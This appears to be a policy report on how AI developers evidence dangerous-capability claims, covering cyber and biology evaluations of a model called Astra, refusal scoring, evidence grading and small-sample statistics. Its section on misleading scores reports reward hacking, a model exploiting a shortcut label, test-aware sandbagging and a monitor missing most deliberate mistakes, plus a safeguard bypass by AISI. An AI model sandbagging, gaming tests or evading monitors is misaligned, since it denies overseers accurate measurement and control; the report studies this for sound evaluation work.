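The cybersecurity claim about Astra changed from "cannot rule out" to a firm claim of capability in 25 days. The threshold was Critical, which a model can meet in either of two ways. It can find and exploit previously unknown flaws (zero-days) "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention", or it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from only a general instruction. Hardened systems have extra protections against attack.

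On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical capability in its model Astra. It had reached this conclusion the night before, from a few days of internal evaluations and expert opinion. It published no scores, so outsiders could not judge how close Astra was to the threshold. But it did say that, in response to the uncertainty, it had paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, monitored the model's agents during training and testing, and arranged for government agencies to test the model.

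By 1 September, OpenAI believed that Astra met the threshold. It had either run three more kinds of test in the meantime or become ready to report tests it had already run.

The first test used flaws that were already public. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. The model could have learned about these flaws in training, so OpenAI built a version from 20 serious V8 flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous flagship. During the test it also found and used two zero-days.

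OpenAI's experts then gave Astra real targets, with up to 64 copies of the model as assistants. Besides the browser attack, Astra went from an ordinary user's permissions to full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours. These results match the definition much more closely than a benchmark score does, because they involve unknown flaws, real software and almost no human help.

The definition also requires "many" systems, and one browser and one operating system are too few to meet it. The security company Irregular, which tested Astra for OpenAI, provided some evidence from a wider range of systems. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and its successes included zero-days in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. However, Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra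 solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

OpenAI and Irregular may have used different targets, time limits or definitions of "hardened", so their results can both be correct. Together, the results show that Astra can break into some well-protected systems without guidance. OpenAI's conclusion that it can break into many was a judgement, which the company worded as a belief. To claim no more than the tests showed, OpenAI could have named the kinds of system Astra had broken into and said that it expected the same of others.

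### Where the High biology thresholds came from

OpenAI used four question sets to decide whether Astra was High in biology. All four test whether a model can help when laboratory work goes wrong, which OpenAI considers one of the main obstacles for a novice. Each set has an indicative threshold, a score that OpenAI takes as a sign, though not proof, that the model may have the capability.

| Test | Questions | Indicative threshold | Astra's raw score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
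|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 108 | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 60 | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156 | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

Three of the thresholds are OpenAI's estimates of the score that would put a person in the top fifth of experts. These estimates come from small groups of experts, with 36 for virology, 19 for ProtocolQA and 12 for TroubleshootingBench. The top fifth of 12 people is two or three people, so a different group could easily have produced a different threshold. For the tacit knowledge test, OpenAI took the most common expert answer to each question and calculated how often those answers were right.

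With refusals counted as correct, Astra scored above the threshold on three of the four tests. OpenAI treated this as enough for a precautionary designation. OpenAI also warned that two of those three, the tacit knowledge test and TroubleshootingBench, may be saturated, meaning that models now score too high for the tests to distinguish between them.

### How refusals change a score

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, so a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have answered. If the evaluator marks refusals as wrong, safety training will make the model look less capable than it is.

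Martino Lena writes in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’* (2026) that OpenAI decided to count Astra's refusals as successes. OpenAI confirms this in the system card, where it explains that it uses the method to calculate "a conservative upper bound on performance". It publishes the raw score next to the adjusted one.

Astra's score on TroubleshootingBench depends on how the evaluator counts refusals. Astra answered 48.44% of the questions correctly. Counting its refusals as correct raises the score to 63.46%, so it must have refused about 15% of the questions. Excluding the refusals gives a score of about 57%. All three scores are well above the threshold of 36.4%.

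The tacit knowledge test is the only one of the four where the choice changes the result. Astra answered 38 of the 60 questions correctly, and the adjustment counted 16 more as correct. The threshold is equivalent to 48 correct answers, so Astra would have reached it only if it could have answered at least ten of those 16.

GPT-Rosalind-6, which OpenAI released in October 2026 for approved biology organisations, provides a partial check. It has the same weights as Astra but refuses less, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026). On this test its refusal rate was 9.4%, compared with 29.2% for Astra. Its raw score was 78.3% (47 of 60 correct), one correct answer short of the threshold, and its adjusted score was 85.0%.

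Refusals therefore fell by about 20 percentage points and correct answers rose by 15. This suggests that Astra could correctly answer about three-quarters of the questions it stopped refusing, though the estimate is rough because OpenAI scored the most common answer from 32 attempts. Counting every refusal as correct somewhat overstated Astra's ability, but by much less than counting them all as wrong would have understated it. It is still unclear whether the underlying model would exceed 80% if it never refused.

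Martino Lena argues that OpenAI presents a value choice as a technical one, because the company had to decide whether it would rather overestimate a dangerous ability or miss it. She considers the choice defensible but wants regulators to make companies identify such decisions. She is right that no measurement can settle which error is worse. The harm is limited here because OpenAI gives both scores and indicates which error it preferred by using the word "conservative".

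Adjusted scores can mislead a reader who wants to compare models. Astra refused more often than earlier models on some tests, so its adjusted scores rose sharply. OpenAI attributes most of those jumps to safety training rather than greater ability. A regulator who saw only the adjusted scores might think Astra was much more capable in biology than earlier models.

The adjusted score is an "upper bound" only on what Astra could have scored in that run if it had answered the questions it refused. The model could score higher with better prompts or further training, which is why OpenAI can call the same evaluations a lower bound on capability.

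SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks and tested Astra for OpenAI, leaves refusals out of its scores. This works well if the model refuses a few questions at random. But in another evaluation, SecureBio found that Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused between 35% and 90% of some question sets. If a model refuses 90% of the questions, its score depends on the other 10%, which may be the most harmless or the easiest.

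The best solution is to test a helpful-only model, a version the developer has trained without refusals. Authors who cannot do that should report the raw score, the refusal rate and the adjusted score, so that readers who disagree with the method can calculate their own result.

### What four scores below the threshold show

OpenAI also had to decide whether Astra was Critical in biology. A model is Critical if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat or could engineer one from start to finish without human help. OpenAI used four proxy tasks, which are safer substitutes for the dangerous work. Where the ordinary version of the model would refuse, OpenAI reported results from helpful-only versions.

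| Proxy task | What the model has to predict | Indicative threshold | Astra's best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAV capsid packaging | How well variants of a virus shell assemble | 0.600 | 0.528 |
| SHP2 protein function | How small changes affect a human protein | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Coronavirus–ACE2 cell entry | Held-out results of an existing laboratory experiment | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Phage–plasmid co-evolution | Which mutations appear in an experiment with viruses that infect bacteria | 9.40 (lower is better) | 12.58 |

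Each task has its own scale. The AAV score measures how well the model's ranking agrees with the laboratory's. The SHP2 score is the share of the variation in the results that the model's predictions account for. The phage–plasmid score is a penalty for giving a low probability to mutations that did occur. If OpenAI averaged this penalty over the mutations and used natural logarithms, as is usual, a model at the threshold would typically have given each of these mutations about 24 times the probability that Astra did.

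The thresholds are based mostly on expert opinion. For three of the tasks, OpenAI used internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts. For one of these, the phage–plasmid task, it also considered how well a simple forecast from past mutations performed. The survey did not cover the AAV threshold, which OpenAI based on other guidance from internal and outside experts. OpenAI calls all four thresholds preliminary and describes setting three of them as "difficult". It does not report in the biology section how much the 14 experts disagreed, which matters because a threshold they nearly all agreed on would deserve more trust than an average of very different answers.

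Astra's scores are evidence against Critical capability. On the AAV task it did no better than GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 0.529, so it did not improve there as it had in hacking. OpenAI also argues that predicting how changes affect a well-studied protein is more constrained than designing something new. A model that does poorly at the constrained task may therefore be unable to do the open-ended one.

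This argument assumes that design requires that kind of prediction, which later work gives some reason to doubt. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published in November 2026, reports that models in the same family can design new proteins with only reasoning and ordinary code. In laboratory tests, proteins based on the designs of GPT-6.2, Astra's successor, showed signs of attaching to five different targets. Specialised biology models helped supply sequences and choose candidates for those tests, and the ability to design a useful protein falls well short of the ability to design a threat. But a regulator could reasonably ask whether a low score on the SHP2 task is good evidence of how well a model can design proteins.

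The four tasks also cover only part of the definition. OpenAI lists five obstacles an expert would face: having a creative idea, designing something new, doing the laboratory work, organising the operation and automating the laboratory. All four tasks concern design, and none tests whether a model could complete the whole process without people.

Outside tests of Astra gave mixed results. SecureBio reported that a helpful-only version of Astra reproduced published biology models to 83% of their original performance, compared with 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On World Class Bio, another of its tests, Astra did worse than Sol. Infobae reported that OpenAI later lowered Astra's score on that test from 61.6% to 59.2% because the original run had allowed web searches and the other models' runs had not.

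A very low score can also be a sign that something is wrong with the test. On a protein-binding task that OpenAI was about to retire, Astra scored 0.0% and the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6%. Each question had five candidates and one correct choice. If the model only had to name the correct candidate, random guessing would have scored about 20%, so a lack of biology knowledge alone can hardly explain Astra's score.

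OpenAI concluded that Astra "does not need to be treated as Critical" in biology. This is a statement about safeguards, not a claim that the model lacks Critical capability. An author could make the basis for the conclusion clearer: "Astra scored below preliminary thresholds on four proxy tasks for biological design. We did not use thresholds for the other abilities that an attacker would need."

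OpenAI began to fill those gaps with GPT-6.2 in November. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes the company's account of a simulated laboratory task that lasted the equivalent of several weeks. OpenAI does not yet have an indicative threshold for this task. Until someone decides what result would be worrying, such a test can inform experts but cannot support a rule-out claim. OpenAI also asked two leading pandemic scientists to try to get ideas for new threats from a version of the model that does not refuse requests. They found that the model "struggles to combine known biological concepts" in creative ways.

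OpenAI's own biology tests of GPT-6.2 showed little progress since Astra, but Sequitur Research, an outside evaluator, found large improvements. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi suspects that the model recognised some of the tests and held back. The disagreement fits that explanation, but it also fits the simpler one that OpenAI and Sequitur measured different skills.

### How Anthropic and Google DeepMind draw their lines

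Anthropic also uses two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. CB-1 covers help with known weapons, and CB-2 covers help with novel ones that could do much greater damage. The division resembles OpenAI's High and Critical, and here too an author may need a precautionary designation for known weapons and a rule-out claim for novel ones. These claims need separate evidence. A good score on questions about standard laboratory work is a reason to worry about CB-1, but it is weak evidence for or against CB-2.

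Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels are the points at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. The company sets an early-warning threshold below each level to leave time to prepare. In August 2025, it reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the early-warning threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but did not claim that the model had reached the critical level.

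An early-warning threshold leaves some margin for error because the company deliberately sets it below the dangerous level of capability. A model that scores under it may still be short of that level even if the evaluators elicited its abilities poorly or next month's version is better. OpenAI's indicative thresholds for Critical biology have no stated margin, so a score of 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600 is less reassuring than it would be if 0.600 were an early-warning threshold. A regulator comparing the two companies would need to ask how far each threshold is from the dangerous level.

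### The 2025 criticism and what has changed

In June 2025, Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, argued that reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic mostly did not support their claims that models lacked dangerous capabilities. He objected less to the scores than to the companies' failure to explain how the scores supported their conclusions. For example, OpenAI's o3 model matched or beat experts on several biology tests, but OpenAI judged it to be below the High threshold without explaining why. Stein-Perlman also thought that companies were not trying hard enough to draw out their models' abilities, and that they published too little for outsiders to judge those efforts.

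Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI, a research organisation, examined biology evaluations in the same month. They pointed out that many of the published benchmarks were close to saturation and tested knowledge more than the practical difficulties of making a weapon. A high score on such a benchmark does not prove that a novice could succeed in a laboratory, but it also means that the benchmark can no longer help to show that the model is safe.

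A precautionary designation answers part of this criticism. A company that applies the stronger safeguards no longer has to prove that its model is below the threshold, so the gap in its argument matters less. But its argument can have the same gap at the next threshold up. OpenAI didn't need to show that Astra was below High in biology, but it still had to give reasons for not treating the model as Critical.

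The Astra card meets some of the objections. OpenAI gives a numerical threshold for each of the eight biology tests it relied on, explains where the number came from, and says how it treated refusals. Stein-Perlman complained that, for o3, readers could not tell what result would have changed the company's mind. For Astra, they can see which scores would have counted as warning signs, but OpenAI does not say how many of the four Critical tests the model would have had to pass to change the designation.

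Companies also have a good reason to withhold part of the argument. OpenAI based its safeguards on detailed scenarios of how an attacker might use a model. It keeps these private because they could help an attacker, but it showed them to selected outside experts. That reason applies less strongly to the EU's AI Office, which receives Model Reports in confidence and can ask how the scores support the conclusion if the public version leaves that out.

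## Grade the evidence behind the claim

An author who has chosen a claim still has to tell the regulator how strong the evidence for it is. Medicine has a shared method for this called GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). Clinical guideline writers use it to rate their certainty about a treatment's effect as high, moderate, low or very low.

The starting level depends on the type of study. Randomised controlled trials, in which chance decides who gets the treatment, start at high. Observational studies compare people who happened to get the treatment with people who did not. They start at low, because the groups may have differed from the beginning. The authors then look for five reasons to lower the rating:

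- risk of bias, meaning that researchers ran the studies in a way that could distort the result;
- inconsistency, meaning that the studies disagree and nobody can explain why;
- indirectness, meaning that the people, treatments, comparisons or outcomes differ from those in the question;
- imprecision, meaning that the studies had so few participants or events that the true effect could lie anywhere in a wide range;
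- publication bias, meaning that studies with unwelcome results may never have appeared.

Authors can also consider raising a rating when well-conducted observational studies show a large effect, according to *Core GRADE 4* (2025), part of a series of papers on the essentials of the method. The paper advises them to suspect publication bias when the evidence consists of small studies funded by industry.

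GRADE users also decide exactly which statement they are rating. The same trials might give moderate certainty that a drug has some effect but very low certainty that the effect is large. HIFA's *BMJ*, a forum post that summarises the series, explains that a rating of high or moderate certainty typically supports a strong recommendation, while low or very low certainty leads to a conditional one.

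### Proposals for grading AI evidence

Frontier AI developers and evaluators do not appear to share such a scale. Several groups have proposed standard formats, but these mostly cover what a report should contain. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) reviews 68 papers and presents a template to help readers reproduce, find and challenge evaluation results. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a Canadian government post written for an international network of AI institutes, lists uncertainty, limitations and conflicts of interest among the things evaluators should disclose. An evaluator could follow either one without telling readers how strong the evidence is.

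*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that partly helps readers make that judgement. For each published score, the tool shows whether others have enough detail to reproduce the result, how complete the documentation is, who reported the score and whether it is comparable with others. Reuel and colleagues applied it to about 102,000 results from 5,816 models, though most of these results don't concern dangerous capabilities. Only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the tool's 5% threshold about half the time. GRADE's check for inconsistency is therefore usually impossible for AI benchmarks, and where it is possible it often reveals a problem.

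*AgentStripes* (2026), a rating scheme for AI agents, is closer to GRADE because it separates a finding from the evidence for it. Judges rate an agent from 0 to 3 on how well it provides a feature, such as a safeguard, and the agent also receives an evidence level. A developer's own statement earns a lower level than code or configuration, and other levels require running the agent. The levels rank evidence by strength but do not give the probability that a rating is correct. The scheme covers the features of agent software, so a regulator could not use it to grade a claim that a model helps people make weapons.

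If somebody created a version of GRADE for capability claims, most claims that a model lacks a dangerous capability would probably get a poor rating. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that current tests are generally "not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour".

### A trial of novices in a laboratory

GRADE was designed for medical treatments, but it can still show how an author might judge AI evidence. The ratings below are only an illustration, and no GRADE panel has assessed this trial.

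Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, describe what they call the largest and longest randomised trial of whether language models help novices in a physical laboratory. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone for 39 four-hour sessions on tasks modelled on making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a stand-in, one that researchers use to deliver genes. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous answers.

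The main measure, registered in advance, was completion of three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The risk ratio, which is the first rate divided by the second, is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). A ratio of 1 would mean the models made no difference.

In a further, unplanned analysis, Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five laboratory tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to the AI models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The earlier interval also ends at 2.62, but it comes from a different analysis, and an author should not present the 1.4 as the trial's main result.

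The trial does well on **risk of bias**. An independent statistician ran the randomisation, and the people who assessed the samples did not know who had used a model. The participants unavoidably knew which group they were in. Twenty-five people left early or missed too many sessions, 13 with models and 12 without, and the main analysis counted them as failures. Four people in the internet group admitted occasionally using AI, but leaving them out did not change any conclusion.

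The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the companies that made the models, was one of the funders. It had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication, although funders had no authority over the design. This is a reason to check for bias, but the study was registered in advance and blinded, so it is hard to see how a funder could have shifted the main result. An author could reasonably leave the rating at high at this stage, but should be more cautious about the pooled estimate, because the researchers chose that analysis after they knew that few people had finished.

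**Indirectness** depends on what the regulator asks. The evidence is direct if the question is whether mid-2025 models helped novices with these tasks. It is indirect if the question is whether a model released in late 2026 could help someone make a weapon, because almost everything about that situation differs from what was tested.

Some of the differences suggest that the trial understates the danger. The models are old, the participants had only four hours of training in how to use them, and 40% of the people with models never uploaded an image. Other differences suggest that the trial overstates the danger. The researchers supplied a fully equipped laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks and did not ask anyone to carry out the whole process from start to finish. Nobody knows which differences matter more, so an author should lower the rating by one or two levels for the regulator's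 second question. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable estimate of worst-case risk.

**Imprecision** is the trial's main weakness. Only nine people completed the core tasks, and if two more people with access to models had done so, their group would have had the higher success rate. The interval is compatible with models cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

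The researchers had expected far more people to succeed, about 19% without models and 40% with them. They calculated that, at the success rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Clarity Research's *Core GRADE*, a Q&A page about the method, allows authors to consider lowering the rating by three levels when a single study has very few events.

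An author with only one trial can't check for inconsistency. Publication bias is also hard to judge. OpenAI mentions earlier "wet-lab uplift studies" in the Astra card, and a reviewer would want to know how many exist and whether all were published.

The rating depends on the sentence that the author wants to write:

| Sentence | Illustrative certainty | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Four of 77 novices with models and five of 76 without them completed the core tasks." | No rating needed | It reports what happened in the trial |
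| "Mid-2025 models did not triple novices' chance of completing these tasks." | Low | The interval ends below 3, but rests on nine successes: two levels down |
| "Mid-2025 models gave novices no useful help with these tasks." | Very low | The interval includes more than a doubling: three levels down |
| "Current models would not help a novice make a biological weapon." | Very low | The same imprecision, with different models and a different outcome |

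Other results in the trial are evidence against the claim that models gave no useful help. People with models got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked and succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues conclude that the models "did not substantially increase" novices' completion of complex procedures. That fairly describes what they observed, but it is too firm as a general finding because the trial would probably have missed a doubling of the odds.

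A report could defend this version: "In a randomised trial of 153 novices, access to mid-2025 models did not measurably increase completion of a laboratory workflow. The trial was too small to exclude a doubling, and it did not test later models or the production of a weapon." A regulator who reads that will know that the trial is a weak reason either to relax safeguards or to say that models are already making novices dangerous.

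### The items in the STREAM standard

Hong and colleagues gave enough detail for a reader to rate their trial. Developers often leave such details out of system cards, so McCaslin and colleagues designed the STREAM standard. They consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. The first version covers chemical and biological benchmarks and has 28 items in six groups.

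| Group | What the report should state |
|---|---|
| Threat relevance | The capability and threat that the test concerns; the results that would rule the capability in or out; a sample question and answer |
| Test construction and scoring | The number of questions; their format and scoring; how the authors wrote and checked the marking criteria. For human markers: who they were, how they marked and how often they agreed. For a model that marks: which model, how it marked and whether anyone compared it with other markers |
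| Elicitation | The exact version of the model; the safeguards that were active, and any adjustment for them; the methods used to draw out its best performance |
| Model performance | Typical or best scores; the uncertainty and number of runs; results under other test conditions |
| Baseline | If people took the test: who they were, how they scored, how their test differed from the model's and how the testers got them to do their best. If not: the reason, and another comparison |
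| Interpretation | The conclusion and how the evidence supports it; what would prove it wrong, and whether the authors set this in advance; expected near-term progress; the time allowed for interpretation before release; notable disagreements |

Several of these items supply what a GRADE-style rating would need. A reader needs the number of questions and runs to judge imprecision, and needs to know which threat the test is supposed to represent to judge indirectness. The item on disagreements helps a regulator because a single agreed conclusion can hide a split among the people who saw the data.

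If information could help an attacker, STREAM allows the developer to show it to an independent third party, such as a government institute, and publish that party's confirmation. McCaslin and colleagues state that STREAM measures the quality of the reporting, not of the test, so a developer could get full marks for perfectly describing a useless test.

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the STREAM standard, which all three had helped write, to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two of them scored each report separately before all three discussed the differences, and they invited the companies to object. The companies had published their reports before the standard existed, so the scores measure the state of reporting in spring 2025 rather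 than compliance with the standard.

For eight of the 23 criteria in the summary, at least one report met the criterion in full. For another eight, at least one report met it in part, but none did so in full. No report met the remaining seven. None gave a sample question, full details of elicitation or concrete conditions under which its conclusion would be wrong. In reporting its best-documented test, OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied, Anthropic 11 of 23 and Google DeepMind only 5 of 19.

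Three examples from the comparison show how an omission can change the meaning of a score:

- Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts, the model beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. (For the virology test, the experts had taken a harder version.)
- OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a virology test with one correct choice per question. When SecureBio used its harder format, in which the model must find every correct choice, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier format had hidden the improvement.
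- Anthropic used a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons but gave no example. Readers could not tell whether the questions required the model to recall facts or to plan.

Two searches found no later application of STREAM to 2026 reports. An informal look at the Astra card suggests that some reporting has improved. OpenAI states the number of questions, their format and a threshold for each of the four tests behind the High designation. Its statement that it "tested a variety of elicitation methods" is much less helpful, because readers can't tell which methods it used on which test.

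### Five ways a score can mislead

Even a fully documented score can be wrong. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) lists five problems that evaluators should check for in every test. OpenAI has an interest in how outsiders test its models, and it asks them to include a run with its own coding tool, Codex. But the five checks are sensible for any developer's models, and OpenAI's own later disclosures show why they matter.

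**Reward hacking** means getting credit through a shortcut. The evaluation organisation METR estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete at a given level of reliability, measured by how long they take a human. Its first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes were hacks, and when METR stopped counting them, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. Readers given only one of these numbers couldn't tell how much the estimate depended on the reviewers' judgement.

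**Refusals** can hide an ability, as they did in Astra's biology tests. The playbook asks evaluators to say how many answers they affected.

**Contamination** means that the answers were in the model's training data or that the model could look them up during the test. OpenAI warned that this may have inflated Astra's 100% score on ExploitBench, which uses publicly known flaws. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled a different published flaw, exploited that instead and still got full credit.

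Whether the model remembered a method or invented it makes no difference to an attacker who uses it to get into an unpatched system. But a remembered method is poor evidence that the model can find and exploit unknown flaws, which OpenAI's definition of Critical requires. Sandbox Bench, another OpenAI test, is better evidence of that ability because all but one of the flaws it uses were unknown to the public. Astra succeeded on 10 of the test's 22 targets, compared with one for GPT-5.6 Sol.

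**Broken problems** can raise or lower a score. In the protein-binding test that OpenAI retired, the model was not supposed to know that only one of the five candidates was correct. OpenAI found that some unfinished versions of the model had inferred this from a label in the test software containing "single_true".

This hint would tend to raise scores, so it can't explain why Astra scored 0.0%. The score might be explained by Astra not being told how many candidates were correct. If the scoring required an exact answer, a model that named two candidates would get no credit even when one of them was right. In that case, random guessing would score well below 20%. OpenAI does not explain the zero, and the safest conclusion is that the test provides little evidence about Astra's ability.

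Faults in a test can also lower scores. OpenAI found that the public marking software for SEC-bench Pro, a test of finding software flaws, could not always identify the cause of a flaw correctly. This limited the score any model could reach, so OpenAI changed the marking method.

**Sandbagging** is the hardest of the five to rule out. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested GPT-5.5 when the model understood that a high score might block its release or lead to the removal of its knowledge, and it still answered correctly. But in 52% of those samples, Apollo found moderate or stronger signs that the model suspected a test. It found such signs in none of the comparison samples. The correct answers are therefore weaker evidence against sandbagging than they first appear.

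Evaluators usually check for sandbagging by reading the model's written reasoning, but this check can get weaker from one model to the next. One monitor caught nearly 100% of GPT-5.6 Sol's deliberate mistakes but fewer than 11% of Astra's. The statement "We saw no sign of sandbagging in the model's reasoning" would therefore be fairly strong evidence about Sol but weak evidence about Astra.

An author should also say whether each problem raises or lowers the score, so the regulator can tell whether the true danger is probably higher or lower than the score suggests. Reward hacking and contamination make a model look more capable, so they weaken a claim that it has an ability. They do not weaken a rule-out claim, because a model that fails despite an unfair advantage has still failed. Refusals and sandbagging make a model look less capable, so they weaken a rule-out claim but do not cast doubt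 on a genuine success.

### Which evidence suits which claim

Evaluators also use evidence other than benchmarks. In expert red-teaming, specialists try to make a model do something harmful or get past its safeguards. An uplift trial, like that of Hong and colleagues, compares what people achieve with and without a model. Developers also survey their staff about how much a model helps them, and they learn from incidents once it is in use.

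| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | How models compare on the same tasks | Whether people can use the ability outside the test |
| Expert red-teaming | That an ability, or a way past a safeguard, exists | How often others would find it, and whether a failed search missed something |
| Uplift trial | Whether access to a model changes what people achieve | The effect of later models or more skilled users |
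| Staff survey | Where employees believe the model helps with real work | How much it helps |
| Incidents in use | That harm has occurred despite the safeguards | How much harm nobody noticed or reported |

GRADE ranks randomised trials highest because the question is always what effect a treatment has. Capability claims concern several different questions, so the ranking of evidence depends on which question is at issue.

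An uplift trial is the strongest evidence for a claim that a model helps novices. Benchmarks are weaker evidence, because a model may answer correctly when tested while a novice using it doesn't know what to ask or can't recognise a mistake. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, the models had done well on biology benchmarks, but the novices who used them did not complete the core tasks more often than the control group. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

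Expert testing is the strongest evidence for the claim that a model can break into a well-protected browser. OpenAI needed only one verified success to show that Astra could do it. A trial with hundreds of novices would have been slower and less informative, because the claim was about the model's ability, not its effect on people. Red-teaming is also the best way to disprove a claim that safeguards are sufficient. According to the OpenAI playbook, AISI's experts found a single method that got past GPT-5.5's safeguards on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had provided.

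A claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability needs several kinds of evidence. A low benchmark score might come from a broken test, and experts might fail because they gave up too early. If a helpful-only model fails a sound test and experts with enough time also fail, each result makes the other more convincing. An uplift trial adds little if hardly anyone succeeds in either group.

Staff surveys are weak evidence for most claims about danger, because people often misjudge how much a tool helps. In the laboratory trial, participants who used models became less convinced over the eight weeks that the models were helping, even though they got further through most of the steps than participants without models. METR has criticised one developer for relying on staff surveys. A survey can still be useful when the claim is about the developer's own research, because staff see work that no benchmark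 covers.

Incidents are the most direct evidence that a harm can happen, because they involve real users, targets and whatever safeguards were in place. A lack of reported incidents is poor evidence of safety because, as the Commission learned from OpenAI and Anthropic, a developer may not know everything its agents have done. The statement "we have received no reports of misuse" is therefore only as reliable as the developer's monitoring.

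When different kinds of evidence disagree, an author has to explain the conflict or lower the certainty. Under GRADE, the difference between OpenAI's and Irregular's results on hardened targets would count as inconsistency. Unless somebody can explain it, the claim that Astra can break into "many" such systems should get a lower certainty rating than the claim that it broke into one.

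## State the uncertainty in numbers and words

A regulator who reads a rating such as "low certainty" knows not to rely too heavily on the finding, but not how far wrong it could be or in which direction. To show this, an author has to separate four sources of uncertainty: the evaluator may have run too few trials, the evaluator may have made too little effort to draw out the model's abilities, the test may be a proxy task that differs from the real harm, and the model may behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested.

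A confidence interval, the range that often accompanies a score, covers only the first of these.

| Source of uncertainty | Likely effect on the result | What the author can report |
|---|---|---|
| Too few trials | Too high or too low | The number of trials and a confidence interval |
| Weak elicitation | Too low | The budget and tools, and whether performance was still rising |
| Proxy task | Too high or too low as a guide to the harm | The known differences and which way each one pushes |
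| Different behaviour under test | Dangerous abilities look weaker, or conduct looks better | How often the model showed signs of recognising the test |

### What 20 failures can show

Suppose a model fails a dangerous task in all 20 independent attempts. Its observed success rate is 0%, but its true rate could be higher. If the model succeeded with probability p on each attempt, the chance of 20 failures would be (1 − p)^20. Setting this equal to 5% gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20), so the 95% upper bound on the true rate is about 14%. If the true rate were any higher, 20 failures would happen less than 5% of the time.

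If a model fails all 20 attempts at a task, the 95% upper bound on its success rate is still about 14%. That rate could be very useful to an attacker, who would have about a 78% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. To bring the upper bound below 1%, the evaluator would need 299 attempts without a success. The evaluator can accurately report that "the model did not succeed in 20 attempts", but "the model cannot do this" claims far more than the test showed.

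The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent. If all 20 used the same poor prompt, they may have failed for the same reason, and the evaluator has learned little about what a better prompt would achieve.

### When two results could differ by chance

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview completed AISI's simulated corporate attack in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10 for the earlier version. Reporting only that the success rate doubled would hide how few attempts were made.

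The Wilson interval is a standard way to calculate the uncertainty in a small number of successes and failures. For an observed success rate p in n attempts, its two ends are:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For a 95% interval, z is 1.96, which gives a range of about 11% to 60% for three successes in ten and about 31% to 83% for six in ten. The ranges overlap widely, so the true rates could be the same, but the overlap doesn't prove that they are. Testing the difference directly is better. Under Fisher's exact test, two equally good versions would show a gap at least this large about 37% of the time. An evaluator who wanted an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 30% to 60% would need roughly 42 attempts with each version.

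The newer version also solved Cooling Tower, the industrial simulation that the earlier version had failed, which gave AISI another reason to call it stronger. A regulator should give that result more weight than the apparent doubling.

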